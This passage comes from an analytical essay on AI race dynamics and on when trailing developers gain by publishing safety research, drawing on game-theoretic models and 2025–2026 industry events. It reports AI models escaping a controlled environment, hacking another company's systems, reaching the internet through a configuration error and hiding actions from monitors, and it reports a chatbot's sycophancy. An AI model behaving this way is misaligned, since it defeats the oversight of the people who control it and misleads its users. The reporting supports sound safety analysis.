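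A company can also slow down for a while and then speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g below one. There is no risk of disaster as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once a firm passes it, the risk per unit of time, or *hazard*, stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold.

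Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the *racing* pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing* pattern, a firm that is behind goes at full speed, but the leader may pause until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both advance at speed g and run no risk.

Whether racing or pacing can last depends on the hazard. Suppose α = 2 and β = 1, the paper's example values, where α is the growth in a firm's profit from its own progress and β is the damage from its rival's. Suppose also that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.3, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because the risk is too small to justify the lost profit. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, so a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, even though both firms would be better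 off pacing. Above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.3, though racing is still an equilibrium. If the hazard is constant, further increases in g eventually remove the racing equilibrium. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to one, because a racing firm moves into danger only slowly when safety nearly keeps up.

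A stream of published safety research would presumably raise g, and a single important paper would lift the threshold once. The effect of that lift depends on whether firms are racing or pacing. Racing firms are already at full speed and cannot go faster, so the whole gain lowers risk. Pacing firms would advance at full speed to the new threshold, so the whole gain becomes progress. This is complete risk compensation, but it is harmless here because the risk was zero before and stays zero.

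Fudenberg and Koh treat the threshold's speed as given, so firms in their model cannot change it by publishing research or keeping it secret. If they could, a follower might keep research secret to prolong the leader's pause, a reason the publication rule leaves out, though this is an inference from the model and not one of its results. Suppose the threshold's speed, g, is 0.5, and the leader has paused one unit above the threshold and two units ahead of the follower. The threshold reaches the leader in two units of time, just as the follower draws level. If the follower publishes research that lifts the threshold by half a unit, the leader pauses for only one unit of time and then moves on at half speed, so the follower needs three units of time to draw level instead of two.

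But the follower would also prolong a dangerous situation, because the leader's existing system stays above the threshold throughout the pause, and a disaster would end the follower's profits too. In this model, though, a leader whose capability is too far above the threshold never pauses, because waiting for safety would take too long. A follower could then gain by publishing enough research to make a pause worthwhile. Withholding and publishing both require the follower to know what the leader would do, and a follower that guessed wrong might keep useful research from a leader that would not have paused anyway.

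### How much of the gain would survive?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a race between three companies, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to capability research, with 5% reserved for safety. Finishing early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

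In Gan's model, S units of safety knowledge multiply the hazard by e^(−S). Companies gain about 0.086 units a month at the baseline rate, so a year of safety research cuts the later hazard by about 64%. In the baseline race, each company spends half its computing power on capability research, the race takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took the duration and the risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% spending share was assumed, and Gan set the importance of arriving early so that companies would choose it. The figures therefore describe a scenario, not a forecast.

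Gan analyses the publication of capability findings. If every company published all of its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by going faster. Each company's research would also advance all the others, and each would take account of all the danger it added. They would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, which takes 69 months and carries a 6% risk. Bostrom worries about openness because competitors who are close together can't slow down without falling behind. In Gan's scenario they can, because they stay exactly level whatever they do. Gan notes that in practice publication is delayed, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too.

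This result doesn't apply to safety findings. Gan says publishing them has a different effect but doesn't work out what it is. A company that publishes only its safety research doesn't change how far ahead any company is, so its rivals still have the same reasons to hurry.

Suppose a trailing developer publishes research that adds 0.1 units to every company's safety knowledge from the start of the race, about as much as each would learn in five weeks. Under the hazard formula, the total hazard over the race, which Gan calls cumulative hazard, falls from 1.386 to 1.386 × e^(−0.1) = 1.254. If nobody changes speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 1 − e^(−1.254), or about 71.5%.

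But the companies in Gan's model speed up once everyone has the extra knowledge. In the baseline, they accept another month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. The extra knowledge makes all the hazards about a tenth smaller, so a month's delay lowers cumulative hazard by only about 0.075, while the benefit of arriving early is unchanged.

Gan's tables allow a rough estimate of how far the companies would shift towards capability research. If they spent 75% of their computing power on it, a further month's delay would save about 0.081, still less than 0.083, so they would spend more than 75%. With the extra knowledge, the probability of catastrophe is 75.9% if they spend 75% on capability research and 78.2% if they spend 95%, the most the model allows. The final risk would therefore be between about 76% and 78%, slightly above the 75% before publication. This range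 is calculated from Gan's figures, but Gan does not report it.

Gan reports that if each month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the risk falls from 75% to 63% if companies don't speed up. But companies respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk ends up at 66%. Across all the productivity increases Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

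When safety research becomes more productive, each further month of it produces more knowledge, which gives companies a reason to wait, whereas a one-off addition to knowledge reduces the danger without making waiting more useful. If this is right, a trailing developer should expect more lasting benefit from publishing work that speeds up others' safety research, such as good tests and experimental tools, than from publishing a finished safeguard. This conclusion rests on a single illustrative model, but it could help a developer that cannot publish everything decide what to publish first.

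Companies that are already going as fast as they can cannot respond to better safety by speeding up. In Gan's baseline with four or five companies, all of them are at the 95% limit. The extra 0.1 units would then lower the risk from 81.4% to 78.2%, and risk compensation would not reduce that gain. Compensation is a greater problem among developers that are holding back partly for safety, because better safety gives them less reason to hold back.

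Publishing can be worthwhile even if risk compensation cancels part of the safety improvement. In the ordinary trailing case of the publication rule, the developer expected to raise its rival's safety level by five percentage points and needed a little over one to break even, so it could lose up to 79% of the improvement. Gan's range of 26–34% is well below that limit, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model compensation cancels the entire improvement, leaving no benefit. Nobody has measured how much of a safety improvement real AI companies turn into speed.

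### Leaving publication to somebody else

If several trailing developers have found the same method, and one publication is enough to get it to the leader, each would prefer that another do the work of publishing it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

Let n be the number of these developers, b the benefit to each if anyone publishes, and c the cost to a developer that does so itself, with c smaller than b. If they decide at the same time, without talking to each other, and all behave alike, each keeps silent with some probability q. A developer that publishes gets b − c for certain. One that keeps silent gets b unless the other n − 1 are also silent, so it expects b(1 − q^(n−1)). In equilibrium the two must be equal, which means

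q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and the probability that nobody publishes is q^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

Publication becomes less likely when more developers could publish, because each relies more on the others. In the ordinary trailing case, the competitive loss was about a fifth of the safety gain, so c/b is about 0.2. With two developers, each publishes with 80% probability, and the chance that neither does is 4%. With ten, each publishes with only 16% probability, and the chance that nobody does is about 17%. This chance approaches 20% as the number of developers grows.

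The dilemma is serious when the cost of publishing is close to the benefit. When the cost is 80% of the benefit, the chance that nobody publishes is 64% with two developers and 78% with ten. When the cost is 20% of the benefit, someone publishes the method 80% of the time, even with a very large number of developers.

c should include only what a developer can avoid by waiting for someone else to publish. It includes the work of preparing a method for outside use, which a developer that waits doesn't have to do. Lost ground in the race may not be avoidable, because a paper that helps the leader pull away hurts every trailing developer, whoever wrote it. A developer that expects someone to publish the method anyway can therefore leave that loss out of c.

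The dilemma also depends on the developers having the same method. If each has a different method that would improve the leader's system, no other developer's publication can replace its own, so each can apply the publication rule to its own method separately. Developers with the same method can still avoid the dilemma if everyone knows who will publish, for example because one of them would lose the least by publishing or because they have agreed on it privately.

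When developers can wait and see whether others publish, free riding is more likely to cause delay than permanent silence, because a developer that sees nobody else publishing this month can publish next month. But if developers wait a long time for somebody else to publish, a method could arrive too late for the most dangerous part of the race. In Gan's baseline, half of the progress towards the most advanced AI and three quarters of the hazard occur in the last three of the 18 months.

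Competitors may free ride on each other's precautions if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which safety depends partly on each competitor's precautions. If both competitors' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.5 and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, each takes a quarter fewer precautions than when only the winner's count. A competitor's precautions partly benefit its rival if the rival wins, so it has less reason to give up speed for them. Publishing a method involves this trade-off only to the extent that it slows the publisher down.

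### How people behaved in an experimental race

The models assume that developers work out their best responses. Fernández Domingos and Han observed how people play their race game, where Unsafe choices make a player faster but risk a setback. Their main regressions cover 338 participants recruited online. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so an average race took nine. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize far larger than the payments for individual rounds.

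The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which a player chose Unsafe, so a player who chose it half the time faced half their group's maximum risk. A winner who then suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but it didn't. They added the group with a maximum risk of 10% later.

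The evidence about falling behind comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe next, in the version of the analysis that gave a significant result. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds were slightly lower with each step behind. The paper's title says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causal.

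The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor. Players who were level and had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. If AI companies respond to each other this way, a trailing developer that cuts corners may lead others to do the same, which could undo some of the good its published research does.

The experiment did not test publication, since players could not help each other. Simulations with AI models do not provide that evidence either. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, seven language models played versions of the same game and differed greatly in how they responded to being ahead or behind. To test whether trailing competitors would share safety research, an experimenter would have to let them give up some of their own payoff to reduce the leader's risk, and lower both players' payoffs if the leader failed.

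## Preparing for another team to build advanced AI first

A trailing developer that wants its research to help the winner has to do most of the work before it knows who will win. MIRI faced an early version of this problem at the start of 2013. It wanted to develop a complete theory of safe AI and use it to build the first advanced AI system, before anyone else could build an unsafe one.

### The case for a backup plan

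Critics of this plan pointed out that MIRI was ahead in developing the theory, which hardly anyone else was working on, but not in building AI. Many groups were trying to build it, and a group that accepts rough methods will usually be faster than one that insists on proof. The critics concluded that MIRI should also develop imperfect safety measures for other people's imperfect systems, such as tools for confining an AI while it is still weak enough to be confined.

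They gave the example of a team with a 10% chance of completing a design that is certain to be safe. The team could instead work on a measure that has a 40% chance of being put into use and, if used, a 40% chance of preventing a disaster. If failure means disaster in both cases, the design gives a 10% chance of a good outcome and the measure gives a 16% chance (0.40 × 0.40). With the same chances of completing the design and getting the measure into use, the measure is the better choice whenever it is more than 25% likely to work.

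The critics allowed an exception for a *fast takeoff*, in which the first advanced AI improves itself so quickly that people have no time to correct it. In that case, only the perfect design might help. If the probability of a fast takeoff is f, the imperfect measure is worth 0.16 × (1 − f), which is less than the perfect design's 0.10 when f is above 37.5%. The critics also warned that people who claim to be 99% sure of such a forecast should lower their estimate to about 70%. But even at 70%, the imperfect measure is worth only 0.048, so a team that could do only one should still choose the perfect design.

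A team can usually work on both the perfect design and the backup, as the critics mainly recommended. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently, then even with a 70% chance of a fast takeoff, adding the backup raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.10 to about 0.143 (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.048). Moving staff to the backup would reduce the chance of completing the perfect design, but doing both would still be better than pursuing the design alone as long as that chance stayed above about 5.5%.

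The backup may also be useful to the team itself. The critics noted that engineers have to compromise when they turn a theory into a working system, and that proofs sometimes contain mistakes, so a team with a supposedly perfect design would want some of the same imperfect protections. But the critics accepted that the groups building the rougher systems might be better placed to develop safety measures for them, in which case MIRI should concentrate on theory. This concern is weaker for a trailing AI company today, because its models probably resemble the leader's much more than MIRI's theory resembled anyone's software.

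A member of the institute replied that the institute probably wouldn't have a lead, though it could try to get one. In the meantime, it could get to know the people most likely to build advanced AI and make its safety research available to them, deciding case by case whether a result was too dangerous to publish. The member was less keen on trying to persuade other projects straight away, since the institute first needed better arguments and more progress to show them.

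Yudkowsky's disagreement was more basic, because he did not believe in measures that are 40% safe. In a conversation with Karnofsky and others later that year, which Open Philanthropy published as a transcript, he said that a team able to make a complex AI 90% safe could almost certainly add several more nines with a little more effort. He also doubted that testing alone could get a team to 90%.

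One of his reasons is that an AI that rewrites its own code may run a separate risk of going wrong with each change. If each change has a one in 1,000 chance of permanently corrupting the system's goals, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 changes is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. After 10,000 changes, it is less than one in 20,000. An imperfect measure that looked 40% safe might then be almost worthless. This calculation assumes that the system makes thousands of such changes and that nobody notices and repairs a corrupted goal. If people can inspect the system between changes, intermediate levels of safety make sense again, and so does the critics' comparison.

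### Four possible courses of the race

A trailing developer has to prepare for four possibilities: it may win after all, a cautious rival may win, a careless rival may win, or the leader may stop before finishing, which would change who is ahead. A *cautious* rival would accept some delay to adopt a good safety method. A *careless* rival would adopt a method only if it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

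The leader's stopping does not settle who wins, so it comes first in the decision tree below. The probabilities are illustrative.

```
Does the leader stop before it finishes?
|
+-- No (80%)
|     +-- the trailing developer wins     3%
|     +-- a cautious rival wins          67%
|     +-- a careless rival wins          30%
|
+-- Yes (20%), and the order changes
      +-- the trailing developer wins    13%
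      +-- a cautious rival wins          37%
      +-- a careless rival wins          50%
```

A careless winner is more likely in the lower half of the tree because a leader that stops for safety is presumably a cautious one. Across both halves, the trailing developer has a 5% chance of winning, a cautious rival 61% and a careless rival 34%.

Suppose the trailing developer has the resources for only one of three research projects. The first is a safeguard that fits only its own design and would raise its safety level by 20 percentage points. The second is a general method, such as a new way of training models, that needs expert adaptation. It would add five points if either the developer or a cautious rival wins, but a careless rival wouldn't use it. The third is a simple general tool, such as monitoring software that works without retraining the model, and it would add three points whoever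 wins.

The table shows each project's value to a developer with an enmity of 0.5, on a scale where 100 is the value of that developer winning the race safely. A point of safety at a rival counts half as much as a point at the developer itself. The figures don't include any loss from helping competitors.

| Project | If the leader doesn't stop | If the leader stops | Before anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
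| Safeguard for its own design | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Demanding general method | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Simple general tool | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

While it is uncertain whether the leader will stop, both general projects are worth more than the safeguard for the developer's own design, even though the safeguard, where it works, is four times as effective as the demanding method. If the leader stops, the safeguard becomes the most valuable of the three. The general projects keep most of their value either way, so they are sensible choices for a developer that cannot predict how the race will go.

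The best way to present the research also depends on whether the winner is cautious or careless. A cautious winner would get the most from a full technical account, including what went wrong. A careless winner is more likely to use software it can install in an afternoon, or to respond to a demonstration that its own model is dangerous. Tests would also help with a careless winner, because a government or a large customer could run them on the company's model even if the company took no interest.

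A developer that waits to learn whether it will win the race may not have enough time left to develop a new safety method. Such methods can take months or years to develop, and the winner may become clear only shortly before the race ends. Even if the leader pauses, the pause may be too short for anyone to start and finish new research. The developer can, however, wait to adapt an existing method to a particular system.

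### How firm the order was in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's first response to losing ground to Google was to try to regain it. According to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models in November 2025 on LM Arena, a public leaderboard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and wanted the company to set aside projects such as its Sora video generator for eight weeks to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. This is only one case, and the danger was mainly commercial.

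In 2026 OpenAI voluntarily slowed its model development. During a test in July, its models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Early evidence also suggested that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives these as the reasons it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". For two weeks, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned training runs were still on hold.

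The second pause began a month later, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and restarted on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

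OpenAI later wrote in an essay that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), which summarises the essay, does not quantify the disadvantage. OpenAI had a reason to emphasise it, because it was arguing for standards that would also bind its competitors.

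The two pauses total 25 days, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's work. Moonshot was 64 days behind when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not have caught up in that time. The three leading companies are so close that a few weeks' delay could plausibly have changed their order, although the rankings alone can't show that it did.

A company several months behind would need a much longer pause, probably by several leading companies at once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has come close to calling for one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a blog post in which he said he believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If the most cautious companies acted on this view and others did not, the outcomes in the lower half of the tree would become more likely.

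Pauses also give a leader time to use other people's research. In August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of its Astra workloads would remain paused until they met a new security standard, and that it was prioritizing safety and alignment work. A company in that position has staff looking for safety methods and is under somewhat less pressure to finish its next model. But it could hardly have used a rival's research during an 11-day pause unless that research was already usable.

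### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

A developer can also promise in advance to help whoever gets close to winning. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

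It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of principles for OpenAI in April that doesn't include it. Altman wrote that he expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this doesn't commit OpenAI to give up the race. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside.

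The documents don't fully support that conclusion. The charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise on 24 June 2026, two months after Altman published the new principles. Altman also promised to be open about when and why the company's operating principles change, and his list doesn't say that OpenAI had withdrawn the charter's promise. It is most accurate to say that OpenAI had not revoked the promise by that date, but its chief executive had left it out of the company's newest statement of principles.

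Even if OpenAI fully honored the promise, it would apply to only one outcome in the decision tree, a win by a cautious rival. It also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The charter gives a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Several companies could meet this condition at once, so it doesn't identify a single project to assist. The charter also doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI who would decide whether a rival is safety-conscious enough.

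Restricting the promise to value-aligned rivals makes it easier to keep. Suppose OpenAI had a 40% chance of winning and gave it up. If its enmity toward the rival were 0.5, its own safety level 0.8 and the rival's 0.6, then under the publication rule its help would have to raise the rival's safety level by 0.4 to justify the sacrifice. With a value-aligned rival as careful as OpenAI, enmity might be only 0.1 and both safety levels 0.8, and a gain of less than 0.04 would be enough.

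A developer that promises to assist another project still needs to do general research beforehand. OpenAI's engineers could move to the other project's problems at short notice, but a control method that depended on the details of OpenAI's own models would be of little use there. The charter also commits OpenAI to encouraging wide adoption of safety research in the AI community, which it can do before any rival gets close to building advanced AI.

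### Can developers add safety to a finished system?

All of this assumes that a method from one team can work in another team's system. Yudkowsky thought this would work in only one direction. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he believed a team that starts with a safe overall design can freely choose many of the parts, including parts from ordinary AI projects. He was fairly comfortable, for example, with putting a conventional image-recognition module into a safe system. But he thought a team that had already built a large AI out of whatever worked probably could not "slide" a safe architecture on top.

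Yudkowsky's explanation depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so it can either notice and correct the error or it works too poorly to be very dangerous. An AI with slightly wrong goals gets no such correction, because a wrong goal doesn't make its predictions fail. He expected specifying the right kind of goal to be about 10% of the work, and building the rest of the system so that the goal survives self-improvement to be the other 90%. A rival that learned only the first 10% from a paper would still have most of the problem to solve.

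Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, compared this to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about how the software will behave choose a different architecture from engineers who only want to solve a problem with as little design effort as possible.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, replied that the more technical work researchers put into a safety method, the later in development another team can add it. Building safety in from the beginning takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody has to persuade the other team before it chooses a design. A trailing developer often has good researchers but little influence over the leader's early decisions, so it should usually prefer methods that the leader can add late, even if they are harder to develop.

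Steinhardt also questioned whether a working AI could be as fragile as Yudkowsky feared, because the world changes constantly and a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became powerful. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that safety might therefore correlate somewhat with working at all. Yudkowsky accepted the correlation but didn't find it reassuring, because even though a safe system has to work, a working system can still be unsafe.

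Later experience partly supports both sides. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training an AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, partly with safety in mind. Other companies, including Anthropic, later used versions of it on language models that had already completed most of their training. This is the kind of late insertion Steinhardt described. It is weaker evidence that rivals will adopt safety methods in general, because the technique also made chatbots more useful, which gave companies a reason besides safety to use it.

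The technique also shows a weakness that worried Yudkowsky, who argued in 2013 that an AI trained to predict what humans approve of would learn a category that includes all the ways of fooling them. In 2025 OpenAI relied more heavily on one-click feedback from ChatGPT's users to train its 4o model. Hindustan Times reported that this change helped make the model so sycophantic that people accused it of worsening some users' mental health problems. Altman thought the company had since dealt with the worst effects. So developers could add the method late and repair some of its failures, but it gave their models a tendency to please people, which isn't quite the goal they wanted.

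OpenAI's repairs in the autumn of 2026 tested a different kind of late safety work, which aims to contain a model without changing its goals. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a statement quoted by The Tribune. OpenAI then patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. The work took less than two weeks and didn't require a new architecture.

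This supports Steinhardt on containment. But OpenAI had also announced new safeguards in August, and a model got around its restrictions again in September. After the later exercise, the company reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This modest claim concerns the models OpenAI had at the time. Yudkowsky's objection was about systems far more intelligent than their builders, and no experience so far has tested it directly.

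OpenAI was also repairing its own systems with its own staff. A more direct test of whether methods transfer between competitors would be for a leading developer to adopt a trailing rival's published method and measure its own risk before and after. Until there are good measurements like this, a trailing developer has more reason to expect its containment and monitoring tools to transfer than its methods for giving an AI the right goals.

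### What a rival needs before it can use a method

A rival may not use a method that would work in its system because adopting it takes too long. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning, an enmity of 0.5 and a 40% risk that its system causes a disaster, and its competitors are equally risky. Adopting a published method would cut the leader's risk by an eighth, to 35%. If the leader understands its own risk, adopting the method is worthwhile unless the delay lowers its chance of winning by more than about 8.6 percentage points.

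Now suppose the leader wrongly believes that its risk is only 2%. It expects the same method to remove a quarter of a percentage point, so it will accept a loss of only about 0.2 points in its chance of winning. The managers of a careless rival may likewise care as much about avoiding disaster as anyone else, but think the risk is very small.

A publisher can respond by reducing the loss from adopting the method or by showing the leader that the danger is larger than it thinks. If a convincing demonstration raised the leader's estimate of its own risk from 2% to 10%, the loss it would accept would rise from 0.2 points to about 1.2. Evidence of danger can matter as much as the safeguard for a careless leader, so a developer that has both should publish them together.

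A safety method that exists only as a paper is much like a software fix that hasn't been released, because it is available in principle but doesn't yet protect users. During its September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so people using the released version were still exposed months later. The Straits Times reported that the developers released a new version after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

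The Brotli case also suggests that safety work on the software around a model transfers most easily between developers. Competing AI companies use many of the same open-source components, so repairing one component can protect several companies without any adaptation. Their models differ more than this software does. A developer with limited time could therefore start with the software, such as tools that restrict a model's network access or record what it does.

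A leading developer may also reasonably distrust a safety method offered by a competitor, particularly one that would slow its work, since a trailing developer benefits when the leader is delayed. Publishing the method helps more than sharing it privately, because independent researchers can check it and say publicly whether it works. The leader would also have good reason to ignore a safeguard that its own inventor finds too burdensome, so the publisher can use the method on its own models first and report how it affected speed and performance.

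Personal contacts may also help, as the reply to MIRI's critics suggested. An engineer at the leading company is more likely to try a method if she knows the people who developed it and can ask them why it fails on her system. Such contacts take years to build, so a trailing developer can't leave this until the winner is obvious either.

The hardest obstacle to remove is limited access to the leader's models. A trailing developer can test its method on its own models and on those the leader has released, but it usually can't inspect the internals of the leader's models or use the ones still in development. Its own models are a few months behind, which is close enough for useful experiments, but the most dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems.

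In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky says that if a system passes 1,000 independent trials under fixed conditions, he is happy to believe that the chance of failure in the next one is below one in 1,000. (At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about three in 1,000.) But this holds only if the next trial takes place under the same conditions, and using a more capable model built by another company changes them. Tests on a publisher's own models can show that a method is promising, but they don't establish a firm upper limit on how often it would fail in the leading developer's system.

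Karnofsky thought many safety problems would be easier to solve once researchers had more advanced AI to experiment on, and that it was a mistake to work on them earlier through pure theory. If he is right, a trailing developer should put less effort into finished safeguards for systems that don't exist yet and more into methods it can test on each new model, so that it can look for trends. If a monitoring technique catches 95% of bad behaviour in a small model, 90% in a medium one and 80% in a large one, it will probably do even worse in the leader's more advanced model, and the leader needs to know that before relying on it.

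Outsiders who get access can find problems that the developer has missed. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

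A leading developer is unlikely to let a direct competitor test safety methods on its unreleased models, because the competitor could learn how the models work. A trailing developer can partly get around this by publishing its tests along with its method, in a form that the leader's staff or an independent reviewer could run. The leader could then check the method on its unreleased models without showing them to a rival. The trailing developer might never learn the result unless the leader reported it.

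## What many independent projects add

Several companies, universities and non-profits may be working on the same safety problem, and one of them might find an answer that the others miss. The leader therefore doesn't have to depend on one trailing developer for safety research.

Teams miss different things because they have different skills and start from different assumptions. Researchers who study a model's internal workings might notice a warning sign that never appears in its answers. Security engineers might find that the same model can switch off its own monitoring. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (Muldoon, 2013) reviews several models of how scientists divide up research and traces many of the benefits of doing so to differences between the researchers.

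### Ten projects with a 10% chance each

Suppose ten companies are working on a safety problem that the winner will need to solve. Each has a 10% chance of solving it and a 10% chance of winning the race, and solving the problem doesn't affect who wins. If they all keep their results secret, the winner has only its own work, so it has a solution 10% of the time. If they all publish, the winner has a solution if at least one company succeeds. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the winner has a solution about 65% of the time.

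This assumes that every published solution works in the winner's system. If another company's solution had a 50% chance of working there, the figure would be 43%.

It also assumes that the ten attempts succeed or fail independently, which is harder to arrange. Suppose all ten projects assume that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is planning, and that there is a 50% chance this is false, in which case every project fails. For each project to have a 10% chance of success overall, it must have a 20% chance if the assumption is true. The winner then has a solution with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45%.

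Adding more projects of the same kind barely helps. Twenty would give the winner a solution 49% of the time, and no number could raise that above 50%, while seven fully independent projects would reach 52%. The number of projects therefore matters less than how independent their errors are.

| Ten projects, each with a 10% chance | Chance that the winner has a solution |
|---|---|
| All keep their results secret | 10% |
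| All publish and rely on one assumption | 45% |
| All publish, with five relying on each of two unrelated assumptions | 56% |
| All publish and are fully independent | 65% |
| All publish, with five relying on each of two assumptions, exactly one of which is true | 67% |

The last arrangement does slightly better than full independence because the projects are spread across the assumptions, so five of them each have a 20% chance of succeeding whichever assumption is true.

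The benefit of publishing for a single company depends on what the others do. If nobody else publishes, its work raises a rival's chance of having a solution from 10% to 19%. If the other nine already publish, its work adds 3.9 percentage points when all ten projects are independent, and 1.3 points when all ten share the doubtful assumption. If the other nine share that assumption but the company's project doesn't, its work adds 5.7 points. In the publication rule, δ grows in proportion to these increases, so a trailing developer with an unusual approach has more reason to publish than one with the same approach as everyone else.

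### How varied is alignment research?

Nobody has measured how closely the errors of different AI safety teams are correlated, but paper counts give some clues. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing each paper among its authors' institutions. On safety and reliability, it credits academic institutions with 438 papers and companies with 255, or 37% of the total. The companies' papers were mostly about alignment or testing and evaluation, and research on the safety of AI agents was "notably absent". That has probably changed, given how much work OpenAI did on containing its agents in 2026.

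Safety research published at conferences is also concentrated in a few methods. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In one tally of 2,328 conference safety papers, only nine were about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Companies and non-profits often publish control research on their own websites, so the tally probably understates the amount.

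*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) maps two groups of researchers who both want to make AI harmless. The safety group worries about deceptive behaviour and human extinction, and the ethics group about present harms such as social bias. The paper reports 83.1% homophily, meaning that links in this literature mostly stay within one group. The separation may usefully preserve different sets of assumptions, but a company that reads only one group's papers gets no benefit from the other's.

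Counting papers can't show whether researchers who use the same method also make the same mistakes. Two interpretability teams might disagree about almost everything, and an interpretability team might rely on the same faulty test as a monitoring team.

### Putting some researchers on the less promising method

Even if everyone agrees about which method is best, some researchers should usually work on another one. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. X-rays seem more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building can reveal this molecule's structure, so they never find it.

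In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability

pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the highest probability that method i could reach with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. A community of N researchers then has the best chance if the number working on method 1 is

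n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

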